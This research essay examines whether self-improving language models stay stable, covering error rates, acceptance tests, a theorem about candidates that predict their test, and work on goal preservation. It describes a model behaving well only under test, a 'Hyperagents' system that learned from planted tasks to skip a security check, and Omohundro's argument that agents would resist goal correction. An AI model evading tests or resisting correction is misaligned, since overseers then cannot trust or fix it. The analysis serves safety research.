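If each round of updates spoils a fraction *s* of a model's right answers and corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong ones, the error rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *c*). Suppose a model starts with 20% of its answers wrong and spoils 0.1% of its right answers per round. Without correction, it gets 71% wrong after 1,000 rounds and eventually gets everything wrong. If an outside check corrects 1% of the wrong answers per round, the error rate settles at 9%, below the starting 20%.

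Real rates wouldn't stay constant, and the sum applies only to errors that the check can detect. A compiler that corrects syntax errors does nothing about a program that runs well but leaks passwords, so *c* is still zero for errors of that kind, however good the compiler is.

With an external reward, the signal no longer comes from the model, and He and colleagues base their hopes for long-run improvement on this. They point out that a compiler doesn't become a weaker verifier as the model improves, whereas a reward computed from the model's own outputs changes whenever the model does. This argument works well for compilers and proof checkers. It is weaker for human users, who are also outside the model but can share its mistakes. If programmers and a coding agent both believe that an outdated encryption method is safe, the programmers' approval reinforces the error.

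### When better models give better signals

Optimists reply that judging is a skill that training can improve too. A model that gets better at mathematics, for example, should also get better at recognising bad mathematics, so each round of training would improve the signal for the next. The loop would then correct errors without outside help.

Fan and colleagues provide some supporting evidence. Their largest model acted on the results of its own tests, while two smaller models kept adding, or submitted, edits that their tests did not support. But these were models of different sizes, all trained by the same company, not successive versions of one model that had taught itself to judge better.

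The argument also holds only if the model's judgement improves at least as fast as the problems get harder to judge. Suppose a model is right half the time, and approves 90% of its right attempts and 30% of its wrong ones. The ratio *a*/*b* in the formula for approved attempts is then 3, so 75% of what it approves is right. The model improves and moves on to harder problems, where it is right a quarter of the time. With the same ratio, only half of what it approves is now right. To return to 75%, the ratio has to rise to 9, which would happen, for example, if the model approved 10% of its wrong attempts instead of 30%.

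So a model can become a better judge in absolute terms and still supply a worse signal, because the cases it judges have become harder. Practising only on problems of constant difficulty avoids this, but the model then has less and less to learn.

In some subjects, checking answers hardly gets harder as problems get more difficult. A hard-to-find solution to the number puzzle Countdown is as quick to check as an easy one, which may help explain why self-verification worked in He and colleagues' experiment. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a long proof as reliably as a short one. He and colleagues cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems that software had translated into a formal language. But the checker confirms only that the formal statement has been proved, so a faulty translation could still give the model credit for proving the wrong thing.

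The condition is much harder to meet for a business strategy, a medical treatment plan or a design for a large program, where the consequences may take months to appear. If a model gets better at judging mathematics problems, we can't conclude that it can judge these.

### How often a harmful update gets through

Developers can also put an acceptance test between the proposed update and the model in use. Even a good test lets some harmful updates through. If each one passes with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

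1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 5% and 50 harmful proposals, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

| Chance that a harmful update passes | 10 harmful proposals | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

The numbers in the top row count only harmful proposals. Cursor reports a five-hour update cycle for its coding agent, and at that rate 500 updates take about 15 weeks. If one in ten were harmful, there would be 50 harmful proposals in that time. An accepted mistake may be small, and a later update may undo it. But there is no particular reason to expect the test that missed it to catch it later, especially if each new version is compared only with the one before.

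The 5% may be too low. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. The project's existing tests rejected 25.3% of revisions that changed the program's behaviour. Test suites found by an automated search rejected 59.9%, but also wrongly rejected 4% of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged. Not every change in behaviour is harmful, and these revisions changed code, not model weights. Still, if harmful updates also passed about 40% of the time, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of three got through.

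A second test on new problems helps when harmful updates pass because of noise. Two independent tests with α = 5% let through only 0.25% of harmful updates, which lowers the chance that at least one of 50 passes from 92% to 12%. But if the tests share a blind spot, the same update passes every time. A test made up only of mathematics problems won't detect that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, however many problems it contains.

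Tests of the 27B model's edit to layer 8 show how noisy small tests can be. Fan and colleagues report three paired tests from the session that produced the edit. Problems that only the edited version solved outnumbered those that only the original solved by 4 to 2, 6 to 5 and 14 to 4. An edit with no effect would do at least as well as 4 to 2 about a third of the time and at least as well as 6 to 5 half the time, so only the last result is strong evidence. The edit did help slightly on new problems, but a model that relied on either of the smaller tests would often accept an edit that did nothing.

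### Reusing the same test problems

Reusing a test makes it less informative, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model proposes 20 edits, none of which has any real effect on accuracy, and software tests them on the same 256 problems. If each edit changes whether the answer is right on 20% of the problems, the standard error of its measured gain is √(0.2/256), or 2.8 percentage points. The best of the 20 will, on average, appear to gain about 5 points. If the model then bases its next proposals on the top-scoring edit, it starts to fit the quirks of those 256 problems.

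Using new problems each time avoids this, but fifty tests of 256 problems need 12,800 problems with known answers. If the system learns from users, whoever runs it also has to make sure that none of these problems has turned up in its training. Pu and colleagues describe a simpler precaution, which is to score the unchanged model again with the same random seeds. If its score moves by three points, a three-point gain for the edited model is little evidence that the edit helped.

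### When the candidate can predict the test

A harder problem arises if a proposed update can depend on the test used to evaluate it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test can handle every such case. They call a test sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects every update is sound and one that accepts every update is complete.

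To show that no test which always finishes can be both, they construct an awkward candidate. Let *p* be the current program, which scores 0, and let *V*(*p*, *q*) be 1 if the test accepts *q* as its replacement and 0 if it doesn't. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the test, runs it on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, *q* outputs 0, so the test has accepted a program that is no better.
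- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0, *q* outputs 1, so the test has rejected a real improvement.

A standard theorem in the theory of computation shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Letting the test make random choices doesn't solve the problem if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping the test secret only makes the candidate it gets wrong harder to find, and a system that sees which proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the test.

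This is a worst-case result, and Moser and colleagues say it doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful tests. A gradient update on mathematics answers is very unlikely to produce such a candidate by accident. The more realistic worry is a weaker version, in which training favours models that behave well during tests and differently elsewhere.

The risk is greater if the model being changed also runs the test. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the unedited model judged every edit. If each edited model ran the next session, an edit that damaged its judgement would also make it less able to notice the damage. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy to zero, and the edited version couldn't have run another session to repair itself.

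### Harms that the test doesn't measure

Moser and colleagues also prove that the test can be sound and find an improvement whenever the batch contains one, provided it runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of candidates. A candidate that starts to run the whole test inside itself runs out of time and scores zero. But the guarantee covers only what a candidate does within the time limit.

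They show how much can go wrong outside it with a chain of programs. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

| Version | Solved within the time limit (test score) | Solved only after the limit | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and destroys another, raising the test score while lowering the true score. None of the programs is deliberately deceptive.

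The example is artificial, but the conditions for it are common. The final check in Fan and colleagues' sessions had a much lower token limit than the later evaluation. An edit that made the model finish sooner could have passed that check while hurting performance on problems that need long reasoning. The successful edits also did better in the later evaluation, so this didn't happen, but the final check alone couldn't have shown that. Moser and colleagues recommend using little compute for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with more.

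A harmful change can also persist after its cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both another agent's instructions and its own improvement procedure. The researchers planted benchmark tasks that were easier to complete by skipping a security check on web connections, and the system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A person can at least read and delete a written instruction, but a similar change in the model's weights would be harder to find.

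### Agents that approve their own changes

Older theoretical work is more hopeful about the stability of a system's aims in particular. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether AI systems would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. In his better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from change.

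His reasoning concerns an agent that foresees the effects of its actions and chooses by a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Suppose its present function is *U*, and it considers replacing it with *U*′. It compares

E[*U* | keep *U*] with E[*U* | switch to *U*′].

Both expectations use *U* because it represents the agent's goals when it decides. A future version that tries to maximise *U* will normally achieve more of *U* than one that tries to maximise something else, so the agent keeps its goals. Omohundro's talk on the paper (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If it let an arsonist change its goals, it would later burn the books it now wants to protect.

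Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, so that changing it counts as success. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or an agent might deliberately come to value revenge and tell its rivals, to deter them from attacking.

The conclusion also depends on how the agent scores the future. If it used its future goals, it could score very well by adopting a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, argue that designers who ignore self-modification are likely to build agents that value the future in one of two faulty ways. They prove that for agents with neither fault, every optimal strategy essentially leaves the agent unmodified.

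An agent that wants to keep its goals must also be able to tell which successors share them. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build a successor only after proving that it will act acceptably. They called the desired result tiling, in which each agent approves the next and the important properties repeat like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting later agents here means formally proving that whatever they conclude will be true.

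An agent that tries to fully trust a successor with the same logic runs into Löb's theorem. Let *T* be the agent's logic. By the theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" for any statement φ, then *T* already proves φ. To fully trust its successor, the agent would need the quoted sentence for every φ, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, which would make its logic useless. The agent can safely trust a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor has to choose a still weaker one, so the chain loses reasoning power with every generation. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the modification is sound.

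Researchers have since found ways to avoid the obstacle. The 2013 work on tiling included two infinite chains of agents whose reasoning power never falls below a fixed level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes systems of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and reason with probabilities, to which the obstacle doesn't apply.

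Others doubted that proofs were the right tool. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that recent successes in AI came from statistical learning, not logic. It adds that a proof about the outside world still depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. The later history of language models supports the objection about methods, but the underlying question of trust in successors remains.

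None of these results guarantees stability for a language model that learns by gradient updates. The optimiser follows the gradient of the training objective, whether or not the update serves any aims the model may have. The kind of agent Omohundro describes would refuse an update that made it burn books, but a language model in training has no comparable step at which it could refuse, even if it could predict the result.

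Methods that let the model write its own examples or edits come somewhat closer, since the model's present tendencies help determine what it becomes. But SEAL's outer loop rewards notes that lead to correct answers, and Fan and colleagues asked for fewer failed answers without a loss of accuracy. Neither set-up required the model to consider whether its aims would survive the updates.

Goal preservation would not always be welcome, because it protects bad goals as well as good ones. Omohundro expected a system with a strong reason to modify itself to treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. By the same logic, it would resist a developer who tried to correct its goals. Gradient updates do not protect a model's goals, but they do allow people to change them.

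### Where researchers now disagree

Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement and suggest that a model could "keep upgrading itself for life". Recursive self-improvement usually means that a system's improvements also make it better at improving itself. Their experiments don't test this, because the sessions are separate. An edit that helps the model finish mathematics answers may or may not make it better at finding the next edit.

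Niu and colleagues make a more modest case for learning in use. They argue that deployed models face changing conditions and individual users' needs, so it is becoming hard to believe that one fixed model can handle everything. This is a good reason to want models that learn in use, but it isn't evidence about whether they would stay stable through hundreds of consecutive updates. A system could also meet some of these needs with updates that it discards after each task.

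He et al. take a middle position, since they expect lasting gains from external rewards but not from rewards the model generates itself. Moser et al. are more sceptical of automation itself and recommend occasional grounding from humans or other outside sources. Their theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a person's decision about whether to accept an update, though people also make mistakes.

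Pu and colleagues offer the most useful way to sort these claims, which is by the evidence each one needs. To show that an update worked, researchers need to compare the system fairly before and after it. To show that the gain lasts, they need to test later versions that inherited it. To show that a system has become better at improving itself, they need to run its old and new improvement procedures from the same starting point with the same resources. Otherwise, gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for gains from a better method. Pu and colleagues cite work in which self-evolving agents could lose their advantage over simple search once both had similar budgets.

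By this standard, most of the methods discussed here repeat an improvement procedure without improving it. TTRL applies the same vote and the same optimiser throughout. SEAL does learn to write better study notes, but people designed the outer loop in which it learns and supplied the answers. Charlie O'Neill warns that models lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates. That warning is about repeated updates, so it applies whether or not the procedure improves.

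The two camps are closer than their language suggests, since Fan and colleagues' own method relies on an answer key and a final test that the model can't alter. The sceptics' theorem doesn't establish how often real updates would pass such a test when they shouldn't. The optimists haven't yet shown a chain in which each edited model makes the next edit. We would learn far more from fifty such rounds, with new test problems each time and separate checks on refusals and older skills, than from eight separate attempts from the same starting point.
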